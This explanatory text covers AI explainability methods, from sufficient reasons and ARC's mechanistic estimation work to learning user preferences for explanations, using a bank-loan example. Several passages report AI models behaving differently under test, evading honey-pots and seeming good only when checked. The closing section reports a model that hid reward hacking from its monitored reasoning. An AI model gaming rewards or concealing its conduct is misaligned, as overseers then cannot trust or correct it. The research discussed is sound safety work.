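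Dropping inputs one at a time, as in the earlier search on the loan refusal, takes less computing because it needs only one check per input, but the result depends on the order. For the applicant whose score is 7, if the program first drops his steady income, it ends with three reasons: his clean record, long account history and low debt. If it first drops his account history and then his debt, it ends with two: his clean record and steady income. Running the search in several random orders and keeping the shortest result takes little extra computing. The bank should then describe the result as a sufficient reason, not as the smallest one.

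Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train the network to mark a short sufficient reason along with each output. They compared this with methods that search for a reason after training. The table gives the average time, the share of the input that the explanation kept, and how often the output stayed the same when they changed the rest. For photographs, they made small adversarial changes, chosen to alter the output if possible. For film reviews, they replaced the other words with a mask symbol.

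| Data | Method | Time per explanation | Share of input kept | Output unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Anchors (search) | 119 seconds | 20.3% | 88.9% |
| Photographs | SIS (search) | 262 seconds | 0.15% | 77.3% |
| Photographs | Trained network | About 0.0001 seconds | 0.46% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews | Anchors (search) | 22 seconds | 1.1% | 39.6% |
| Film reviews | SIS (search) | 15 seconds | 22.6% | 97.9% |
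| Film reviews | Trained network | About 0.001 seconds | 29.0% | 98.1% |

The trained networks were far faster in every test, but they did not always give the shortest or most reliable explanations. On film reviews, SIS produced shorter explanations that were almost as reliable. Anchors kept very few words, but these often failed to preserve the output. Anchors also reached the ten-minute time limit on a fifth of the reviews.

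The speed comes from moving the work into training, which took at least twice as much computing as usual. This can also reduce accuracy, which fell by 4.7% on the photographs but by less than 1% on the film reviews. A bank would have to weigh the extra wrong decisions against the faster explanations. For a refusal letter that can wait overnight, a search may be the better choice.

The training also gives no guarantee for a particular output, since nearly one in five of the marked sets for photographs failed the test. But checking a marked set takes the bank much less computation than searching for one. The bank can run the network a few hundred times with the marked inputs fixed and the others drawn at random, and start a search only when the marked reasons for a refusal fail.

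## Deciding how deeply to explain a model's internal workings

Sufficient reasons and Shapley values usually explain one output at a time. A bank could explain every refusal it has sent and still not know how its model would treat an unusual new applicant. A mechanistic explanation describes how the model's parts produce its behaviour, so it can cover inputs that nobody has tried. It takes far more work, so a developer has to decide who needs it and how detailed it should be.

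### When a user needs the internal workings

The refused applicant doesn't need a mechanistic explanation, because she can learn what to change from two sentences. An engineer may need one to repair a fault inside a neural network. An auditor needs one when he has to rule out failures too rare to find by testing.

An evaluator can estimate when testing stops being practical. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the evaluator needs about 3,000 random tests without a failure. For less than one failure in a billion uses, the number rises to about 3 billion, which would take 95 years at one test per second.

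The model may also behave differently in tests. AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, notes that a very capable system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", situations set up to tempt it into misbehaving. Running it on many inputs therefore probably won't show whether it would undermine human control in unusual circumstances.

*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict rare failures from a model's weights, illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating that chance by checking only whether a catastrophe occurs would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but estimating the chance of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

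The saving depends on the explanation being right that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An auditor who relies on a mechanistic explanation therefore needs a way to score it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to score an explanation is to use it to prove something about the model. The auditor could prove that the bank's loan program refuses everyone with a past default by running it on all eight combinations of the other inputs. Because he knows the weights, he can instead add up the other three weights and compare the total with the threshold. With 30 inputs, testing every combination would take more than 500 million runs, while the second method would require adding 29 weights.

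If he understands only part of the program, he can prove less. Suppose he knows that a long account history and low debt each add between 0 and 1 point, but not how much. To prove a minimum approval rate, he has to assume the worst case, that they add nothing. He can then guarantee approval only for applicants with a clean record and a steady income, who make up 4 of the 16 combinations, or 25%. The true rate is 5 out of 16, or 31.25%.

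Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They differed only in the random seed used for training, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers examined the internal workings of one transformer and found that it uses a simple method. Its attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold for every step up in size, and it copies the number it attends to most. Measurements on the other 150 transformers showed that they work the same way.

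They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. Each strategy calculates a minimum accuracy for a given transformer, and the researchers measured a proof's length by the arithmetic operations in that calculation. They also counted how many numbers the explanation left to be filled in by observation. These are four of the strategies, with the bounds averaged over all 151 transformers:

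| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Split the model into its main paths and check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without a refinement for parts that barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

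The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. An auditor who needs a guarantee of 90% should choose the second, and one who needs 99% has to run the model on every input.

The last two rows show how much a better understanding of the model improves the guarantee when the proof stays about the same length. The refinement uses the fact that some parts of the transformer hardly vary with certain inputs, and it doubles the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found tighter bounds for transformers that more closely matched their simplified description. The bound therefore gives some indication of how faithful an explanation is, although it can also be loose because the proof technique is crude.

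The operation counts don't include the time the researchers spent figuring out how the transformers work. The same analysis applied to all 151 networks because they had all learned the same method, but a developer with a single large model would have only that model to apply it to.

The greatest difficulty was noise, because a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out combines in the worst possible way. If 10,000 errors of size 1 all pointed in the same direction, they would add up to 10,000, whereas independent errors would typically add up to about 100. In the transformers, small errors in several matrices multiplied into a worst case orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so some of the proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their project,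 has since concentrated on such estimates.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC judges an explanation by how accurately a program can use it to estimate the model's average behaviour with a given amount of computation. The competing method is random sampling, which runs the model on random inputs and averages the results, and requires no understanding of how the model works.

As with sampled Shapley values, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For a rate p, such as an accuracy or an approval rate, a single run has a variance of p × (1 − p), so the typical error is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ number of runs). If the auditor ran the loan program on 10,000 random applicants, his estimate of the approval rate would typically be off by √(0.3125 × 0.6875 ÷ 10,000), or 0.46 percentage points.

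He can get the exact answer from the formula with a few multiplications. Approval requires a clean record, which half of all applicants have. Half of those applicants also have a steady income and get the loan. A quarter of the others with clean records have both a long account history and low debt, so they get it too. The approval rate is ½ × (½ + ½ × ¼) = 5/16.

ARC conjectures, in its matching sampling principle, that every setting of a network's weights has an explanation that lets a "mechanistic" program be at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. The explanation would be at most a fixed multiple of the weights in length.

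"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC's working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is that a mechanistic program must never extrapolate from observed behaviour to unobserved behaviour. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allow about a million combinations, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The program then checks a hundred combinations and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic program would change its estimate only for the hundred combinations it checked, giving an average of about 0.0001, unless there was an explanation for why other combinations should also give 1.

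This looks perverse for an ordinary model, because a hundred identical results are good evidence. But ARC is concerned about a model that training may have shaped to look good whenever someone checks it. Good behaviour on the checked inputs would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves on the others.

An explanation could also just state the answer to the question used to test it. ARC therefore requires it to support accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same model, which is similar to testing a user on new cases instead of the one she read about.

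The principle guarantees only that a good explanation exists, so ARC has a second version in which a program builds the explanation while the model trains. The program may use about as much computing as the training itself, which would roughly double the computing needed to make the model. Building the explanation after training might not work, because a network's finished weights could in principle be as unreadable as a scrambled program. Most cryptographers believe a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs.

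### Counting the surprises in a ten-parameter model

ARC uses "surprise accounting" to judge whether an explanation is complete, because an explanation that beats sampling may still be incomplete. Surprise accounting measures, in bits, how much of the model's success the explanation leaves to chance. A fact with a probability of ½ has one bit of surprise, and a fact with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>11</sup> has 11.

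The total is the surprise in the facts that the explanation relies on plus the surprise that remains in the model's performance once those facts are known. A vague explanation leaves too much of the performance surprising, while one that lists thousands of separate coincidences relies on too many surprising facts.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) works through an example of a network with ten parameters (weights). The network reads two numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

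The network produces one score for each position and chooses the position with the higher score. For input numbers x<sub>0</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>, the difference between the scores is always a<sub>0</sub>x<sub>0</sub> − a<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub>, where the coefficients a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub> are positive. If the coefficients were always equal, the network would never make a mistake, but their values vary across six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two regions contain the line x<sub>0</sub> = x<sub>1</sub>, so the coefficients there must be almost equal for the network to be right.

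| What the researchers checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub> is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub> agree to within 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup> in each of the other two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The last check also gives the error rate. The network is wrong only in the thin slivers between the line x<sub>0</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> and the line where its two scores are equal. These slivers take up about 1 part in 2π × 2<sup>11</sup> of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Almost no surprise remains in the performance, so the total stays at 40 bits. Without this check, the facts in the explanation would have carried only 18 bits, but the near-perfect accuracy would still have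 been a surprise and added to the total.

ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the model. Choosing the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, is 10 bits of selection, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. ARC thinks a total of 40 bits "plausibly" matches the selection here, since training probably had to make those two pairs of values nearly equal. But it did not measure the selection independently, so the verdict of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

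The explanation also took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same accuracy. It was useful to a developer too, because it let the researchers write by hand ten new weights that get every case right.

### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand models fully. ARC's researchers have studied three of the networks that find the second-largest number.

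| Parameters | Numbers read | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full understanding, and far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding, and about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding, and no adequate estimate of accuracy |

The researchers checked every region of the smallest network, but this soon becomes impossible because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Each check also adds to the explanation's surprise. At 32 bits each, the 432 weights hold 13,824 bits. An explanation with more surprise than that can't count as full understanding, because training can't have put more selection into the weights than they can hold. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries between its parts to limit the number of checks.

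In the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 internal units do. Some of these track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. These values help find the second-largest number because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, although it needs 22 units.

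ARC doesn't accept that as an explanation of how the trained network works, though many readers would. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that nobody has matched to the hand-built design. The descriptions of the first five are only approximate, and their small errors build up from part to part, a problem Gross and colleagues also had. ARC's test reveals the gap because the researchers can't work out the network's accuracy from their description.

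ARC has challenged others to produce a mechanistic method that estimates the network's accuracy at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing. At 95.3% accuracy, a single sampling run has a variance of 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of √(0.045 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.21 percentage points. The typical error is 2.1 points with 100 runs and 0.02 points with a million. The method has to match or beat sampling on average over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, because a single estimate could be close by luck.

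Nobody appears to have met the challenge by early December 2026. Readers have posted descriptions of more of the units but have not deduced the accuracy from the weights. In June, an ARC researcher wrote that the organisation did not fully understand any non-trivial example of learned structure, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Progress on untrained networks

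ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of a simple layered network without running it. The method starts from known statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and works out the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several mathematical problems, again without learned parameters.

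How computation is measured matters when setting a budget. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) counts arithmetic operations, but notes that a small fraction of them take up most of the running time. A method can therefore use fewer operations than another and still take longer to run.

In June 2026, ARC and AIcrowd opened a contest to improve these estimates (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes and began with random networks of eight hidden layers, each 256 units wide. Sampling was still the best approach in the first phase, according to a personal blog post by jamesrahenry, *predicting a network without running*.

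None of this yet explains anything a network has learned. Hilton compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

ARC had also conjectured that a mechanistic method can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. An OpenAI model found a counterexample, as Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a mechanistic method do as well as sampling.

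The counterexample matters for scoring explanations because ARC had hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a purely formal test, under which any method that strictly beat sampling might count. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random, also undermine this test because they often beat sampling in the same way without using any understanding of the model. Beating sampling therefore does not show that a method explains anything, and a person still has to judge whether the method works from the model's structure.

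### Tracing circuits in large language models

Nobody has an estimate of this kind for a large language model. Researchers studying a model's internals usually trace its circuits one prompt at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a second network, with more readable units, to imitate parts of the model. Then they map how those units influenced one another in producing the answer. Training the second network takes computation before any tracing begins, and the map can be wrong wherever that network differs from the model.

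Anthropic reported in March 2025 that its maps of a model's internal workings gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Understanding the circuits took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. If each prompt took three hours, each insight would take about 12 hours of an expert's time. Better tools may have reduced this time since then. The success rate is also based on the researchers' own judgement of what satisfied them rather than on a test of what they understood.

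Given how much work it takes, circuit tracing makes sense for a few important outputs, such as one that has revealed a serious fault. It can't support a claim about everything the model might do.

### Full understanding or enough for the task

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a full understanding of a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now picks specific problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI, tries to solve them directly and measures progress with experiments.

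ARC argues in *AlgZoo* that the field has worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks that AlgZoo's networks perform, so anyone who hopes to fully understand a large language model should first be able to explain a network with a few hundred parameters.

AlgZoo's results can support either side. They show that partial descriptions that sound convincing may fall well short of accounting for a model's performance, as ARC says. They also show how far away full understanding is. If specialists can't yet fully explain a model with 432 parameters, a developer whose model has billions can't wait for a complete explanation before fixing a fault.

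The choice depends partly on whether the user can check the result in some other way. An engineer who suspects that one part of a network causes an error can change that part and see whether the error disappears. If it does, and nothing else gets worse, her explanation was deep enough, even if much of the network remains unexplained. For a task like this, the DeepMind team's approach is the sensible one.

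An auditor who has to rule out a rare catastrophe has no such check, and the cause could be in something his explanation leaves out. His explanation therefore has to cover every part that could affect the property he cares about, but it may only need to describe most of them roughly. For example, to prove that nobody with a past default gets a loan, he only needs to know that the other inputs can't add up to 5 points, not how many points each one adds.

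For large models, no method can yet give him even that. He has to combine tests, partial explanations and limits on how people use the model, and he should not describe the result as a guarantee. ARC's own aims are also closer to the pragmatic side than the dispute suggests. It mainly wants to estimate the probability of rare failures, and it expects that even partial success could be useful.

### Explanations that only a program can read

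ARC expects a program, rather than a person, to read its explanations and estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic output. In *Competing with sampling*, it writes that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human.

An obvious objection is that the estimate isn't an explanation. Explaining something means helping someone understand it, and the auditor who receives the estimate understands the model no better than before. Harding and colleagues also require an explanation to cite a real cause, which a probability alone doesn't do.

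ARC replies that neural networks probably contain structures too complex for any person to understand fully, so insisting on readable explanations would mean accepting incomplete ones. Its estimates also depend on reasons in a way that sampling does not, because a mechanistic program can't predict unusual behaviour until the explanation includes a structural cause for it. ARC partly concedes the point about terminology, calling its approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability".

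What a user can do with such a file matters more than whether it counts as an explanation. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe enough to release may need only a reliable estimate of its failure rate. A developer could also train the model to lower that estimate. But neither would learn from it which situations are dangerous or why. An engineer who has to find a fault needs more than the estimate, and so does an applicant who was refused.

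The auditor also has to know that the estimate is reliable. This is easier with a compact proof, because a simple program can check each step and he can trust the result without reading the proof. ARC doesn't require its estimating program to be able to verify the explanation it receives. It expects the accuracy to come from a general guarantee about the method, averaged over the randomness of training. Until ARC has such a guarantee for trained networks, the auditor would be relying on an estimate without being able to check it or read the explanation behind it.

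## Adjusting explanations through repeated user feedback

Someone who receives a short explanation can respond to it, while an auditor can't dispute a file he can't read. The loan officer can ask how long an account history has to be, request a shorter note, or object that the program got a case wrong. A bank that collects such replies can improve its explanations over time. It can also draw the wrong conclusions from them, because users who know whether they like an explanation often can't tell whether it is true.

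### Correcting the model through its explanation

Some feedback changes only the explanation. If the officer asks for fewer technical terms, the model still makes the same decisions. Other feedback changes the model. If he says that account history should count for more and the bank raises its weight, some future applicants will get a different decision. If an applicant reports a wrong entry in her file, the bank corrects her data and runs the same model again, so neither the model nor the explanation's style changes.

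Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a way to correct a model through its explanations. The system explains each prediction to the user, who explains any correction back to the system. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) calls this the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive learning, where people train a model by responding to its outputs.

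The prototype was an email program that sorts messages into folders. Suppose Alice wants a message from Bob about hockey to go into her sports folder. If she only moves it there, the program can't determine whether she did so because of Bob or hockey. If the program shows her the words it relied on, she can raise the importance of "hockey" herself.

The program compares how probable each word is in each of the two folders. For example, if a word is three times as probable in hockey messages as in baseball messages and appears twice, it multiplies the odds in favour of hockey by 3² = 9. The screen shows words with larger ratios in larger type, coloured by the folder they favour. A bar chart shows the folder sizes, which also affect the prediction. When a user changes a word's importance, its probability changes too, so the explanation still matches the model.

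In explanatory debugging, a system explains its predictions to users, who then explain any corrections back to the system. Kulesza and colleagues found that this approach increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system. They recommend that explanations be sound and complete without overwhelming the user. They also recommend letting users act on an explanation, see the effect of each small change, and undo it if it makes predictions worse.

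These principles limit the choice of model. A neural network, for example, usually has no single weight for "hockey" that Alice could increase. The researchers chose a simple model that could respond immediately, and left open how well others would work.

A bank also has a reason to separate feedback on explanations from feedback on decisions. Alice's corrections affect only her own email, but a loan officer who adjusted a weight would change the rule for every applicant, so his objection to a decision should go to the engineer as a proposal. A single thumbs-down button isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether he found the explanation unclear or the decision wrong.

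### One round of the feedback loop

For feedback about the explanation itself, one round has five steps:

1. Show the user an explanation that has already passed a faithfulness test.
2. Collect a signal, such as a question or a choice between two versions.
3. Update the record of what this user prefers or already knows.
4. Test the updated explanation on a case the user has not seen.
5. Stop if the user meets the pass condition and the last few updates have brought no improvement, or if the loop has reached a limit set in advance.

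Signals differ in how much they reveal:

| Signal | Example from the loan officer | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | "Does her debt matter here?" | A fact he needs | He may stay silent because he is busy |
| Choice between versions | He picks the shorter note | Which one he likes | He may like a false one |
| Correction | "Her income is steady" | A possible error in the data or the model | He may be mistaken |
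| Test answer | He predicts the decision on a changed file | What he understood | It covers only the cases in the test |

Feedback also takes up the user's time. If the officer chooses between two versions 30 times and spends 20 seconds reading each version, he spends 20 minutes in total. If the resulting notes save him ten seconds on each of his 40 daily files, he recovers that time in three working days. The refused applicant receives only one letter, so she could never recover the time she spent giving feedback. The bank should use paid test readers to improve her letter before she sees it.

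### Learning preferences from choices

People find it hard to state how much they care about length compared with vocabulary, but they can easily pick the better of two versions of an explanation. A preference-learning program estimates these priorities from such choices. It scores each version by multiplying each of a few properties by a weight and adding the results. After each choice, it adds the chosen version's properties to the weights and subtracts those of the rejected version.

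Suppose the bank describes its notes by the number of reasons and the number of technical terms. Both weights start at 0, and a new loan officer makes three choices:

| He picks | He rejects | Change in weights (reasons, terms) | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reasons, 1 term | 1 reason, 3 terms | +1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| 2 reasons, 2 terms | 1 reason, 1 term | +1, +1 | 2, −1 |
| 2 reasons, no terms | 1 reason, 1 term | +1, −1 | 3, −2 |

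The weights from his first choice would have predicted his second incorrectly, because they give the note he picked 1 × 2 − 2 × 2 = −2 points and the note he rejected 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. After the update, the notes score 2 and 1, which is the right order. By the end, each reason adds 3 points, each technical term subtracts 2, and the weights fit all three choices.

They also imply that he would prefer three reasons to two, and four to three, although he hasn't been asked about this. He may like two reasons best, which no weighted sum of these two properties can express. If the number of terms stays the same and each reason is worth w points, one, two and three reasons contribute w, 2w and 3w. The middle score is always halfway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

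The bank can solve this by adding a property that equals 1 if a note has exactly two reasons and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights start again at zero and all the notes have the same number of terms. The officer picks two reasons over one, and then two over three. The weight for the number of reasons rises to 1 and returns to 0, while the weight for the new property rises to 2. Notes with one, two and three reasons now score 0, 2 and 0. The bank has to guess that the officer prefers two reasons. It could avoid guessing by using a separate yes-or-no property for each number of reasons, but it would then have more weights to learn and need more choices from the officer.

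Another possible addition is the square of the number of reasons. Suitable weights exist, since a score of 4 × reasons − reasons² gives 3, 4 and 3 points to explanations with one, two and three reasons. But the simple updating rule doesn't find them from the same two answers. The squares are 1, 4 and 9, so the first answer raises the weight on the square by 3 and the second lowers it by 5. The program ends with a weight of 0 on the number of reasons and −2 on its square, and predicts that the officer prefers one reason. Researchers often rescale properties because those with a wide range can dominate the learning.

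### What happened when people taught a program their preferences

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of learning on Sudoku. Each explanation shows why a number must go in a cell by citing numbers already in the grid and rules about rows, columns or blocks. Researchers often choose the explanation that cites the fewest items, but it is not always the easiest to follow. In one example, an explanation with four numbers and three rules was harder to follow than one with eight numbers and a single rule.

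An older method, the Choice Perceptron, shows the user the best explanation according to the current weights, along with another that scores well but differs from it. After a few rounds, the second is often no better than the first on any property, so the user's answer is predictable and teaches the program almost nothing. The new method, MACHOP, requires the second explanation to be better in at least one respect. It also looks for differences in properties that seem important or that it has rarely tested. The emphasis on property i is:

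u<sub>i</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> + 2 × √(log(number of pairs shown) ÷ N<sub>i</sub>)

N<sub>i</sub> is the number of pairs in which the two explanations differed on that property, and q<sub>i</sub> is the share of those pairs in which the user chose the one with less of it. Suppose the loan officer has seen ten pairs. Eight differed in technical terms, and he chose the explanation with fewer terms in seven of them, so the emphasis on terms is 0.875 + 1.07, or about 1.9. Only two pairs differed in the number of reasons, and he chose the explanation with fewer reasons once, so the emphasis on reasons is 0.5 + 2.15, or about 2.6. The next pair should differ mainly in the number of reasons, because there is less evidence about that preference.

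Thirty people taught both methods their preferences. The researchers then generated explanations for the 56 steps of a new puzzle and asked people to choose between the learned explanation and the smallest one, or say they had no preference.

| Choices made during training | MACHOP preferred to the smallest explanation | Choice Perceptron preferred to the smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 16.2% |
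| 30 | 70.7% | 44.8% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 38.8% |

Both columns compare a method's explanations with the smallest explanation, so the two methods were never compared directly. Even so, after 30 or 50 choices, no participant picked the older method's explanations more often than MACHOP's. People waited three seconds or less on average for each new pair, so the method is fast enough to use live. But the experiment took each person 45 to 90 minutes, and it measured which explanations they preferred, not whether they solved puzzles better.

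Asking users to rank several explanations at once can reduce the number of questions. In *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026), a user ranks a few "if–then" rules that explain a neural network's output. The program then looks for weights that reproduce the ranking. Usually many sets of weights fit, so one version of the method draws 10,000 of them at random and uses their average to rank all the rules, including those the user never saw. Accuracy improved with longer rankings, but these take users more effort, so Greco and colleagues suggest 7 to 12 rules as a compromise.

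In the worked example, the network classifies a tissue sample as benign and a simulated user ranks ten rules. The program's top-ranked rule was not among those ten, but it was the simulated user's favourite. The program's five highest-ranked rules were also the user's top five.

The weights were less accurate than the ranking. The simulated user cared more about brevity than about any other property, but the program gave brevity a weight of zero. Eight of the ten rules had the same length, so the ranking contained little information about how much the user valued brevity. A bank that learned weights from notes of similar length could make the same mistake and then produce notes that are far too long.

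The researchers simulated all the users in this study and gave them preferences of exactly the form the program assumes, but real people may not rank explanations by a weighted sum. Foschini and colleagues also ran simulations, in which MACHOP cut the loss from choosing the wrong explanation by about 80%, but their test with 30 people is much better evidence that the approach works.

### Keeping track of what a user already knows

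A system can't tell from a record of a user's preferences what the user has understood. In conversation, people infer this from which questions a listener does and doesn't ask. *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this inference.

Alice is leading Bob to a shop, and he asks why they are going a particular way. A street may be closed, a shop may be shut, the bank's staff may be on strike, or Alice may need cash. Bob could be wrong about any combination of these four facts, so there are 16 possible versions of his mental model. Alice assumes that he usually asks about a move that surprises him and rarely asks about one he expected. She uses his questions and silences to update the probability of each version, then chooses what to say.

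Her score for a possible answer has three parts. She gains points for making her current and later moves less surprising to Bob, with later moves counting for less. She loses points for each statement she makes, and more for telling him something he already knows, which could seem condescending.

In one scenario, Bob says nothing when Alice turns east, but asks why when she turns south. People thought she should answer that she doesn't need cash, not that one of the shops is closed. Bob would probably have asked about the first turn if he hadn't known the shop was closed.

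The researchers recruited 100 people to choose Alice's answers in 15 such scenarios. The full model accounted for 88% of the variation in their choices. This fell to 51% without the penalty for repeating known facts, and to 81% without the value of preventing later confusion. Removing the inference about what Bob knew lowered it only to 86%, although that inference mattered in particular scenarios. The study tested how people think Alice should explain her route, but it didn't measure whether a listener would have understood more.

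A bank's assistant could apply the same reasoning to its officers. Suppose it is 50% sure that an officer knows account history can decide a case. He then reads a refusal that turned on account history and asks nothing. If he would ask 80% of the time when surprised and 5% of the time otherwise, the probability that he knew rises to:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%

The assistant could then leave out the general point about account history next time. But if the officer is so busy that he asks about only 10% of the things that surprise him, the same sum gives 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, so his silence is almost no evidence either way. An assistant that ignored his workload would gradually stop explaining things to someone too busy to ask about them. Before the assistant drops a fact from his notes, it should check his understanding with a question, such as what the program would decide if the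 account were older. It must never drop a fact that he needs to know for the current decision.

A question from an expert doesn't always mean that something confused him. In the exam study by Li and colleagues, experts mainly used the assistant to confirm what they already believed, while less experienced people used it to learn. With the assistant that adapted to expertise, participants said they had worked out the answer from its response for 35% of the questions whose answers they didn't already know, compared with 18% for the ordinary assistant. The adaptive assistant gave the answer directly less often. That may have made participants think harder, but on a deadline they might have preferred a direct answer.

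### Too few answers and changing needs

A program that learns from a few choices can do worse than one that doesn't learn. After ten choices, the Sudoku players still preferred the smallest explanations to those from either learning method. The older method had improved by the 30th choice but worsened again by the 50th. Foschini and colleagues think it had overfitted, meaning that it had adapted to chance patterns in the answers it had received, probably because it kept presenting versions close to the one it ranked highest.

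The bank can guard against this by holding back some of the officer's choices and using them only to test the weights. If the weights correctly predict nine out of ten held-back choices, they probably reflect the officer's real preferences, since random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. The bank should keep giving the officer the standard note until the learned notes beat it in such a test.

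Weights can also go out of date. Foschini and colleagues assume that a person's preferences stay the same from puzzle to puzzle, but the novices Li and colleagues studied preferred long answers once they had time to read them. An officer who chose detailed notes in his first month may not want them in his sixth, or on a busy day.

One remedy is to give older choices less weight. If the program multiplies its weights by 0.9 before each update, a choice made ten choices ago counts for 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35% as much as a new one. This helps with gradual changes but not with a busy Friday, since the program would need several choices to adjust and several more to return to normal. For temporary needs, a button that shortens the note works better. The program should treat a press of that button as a request for today, not as evidence of a lasting preference.

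### When the loop rewards what pleases

Collecting more feedback doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A system that kept the highest-rated film explanations would have kept the ones that invented the viewer's tastes. Similarly, the satisfaction of the people learning about pensions would have provided little basis for choosing useful explanations over empty ones.

Companies already tune language models for approval on a large scale. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reward model learns from pairs of answers which ones people prefer, then scores each new answer to guide the language model's training. This resembles the officer's table of choices, but on a much larger scale and with a neural network in place of the two weights. The paper cites studies in which reward models relied on superficial features that had little to do with an answer's quality. A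 bank that uses a language model to write its letters may therefore be using a model already trained to produce answers people like, before any applicant gives feedback.

Pressure on the text can also hide what a model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its approach to the model's safety, describes a small training run, separate from any released product, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

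*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

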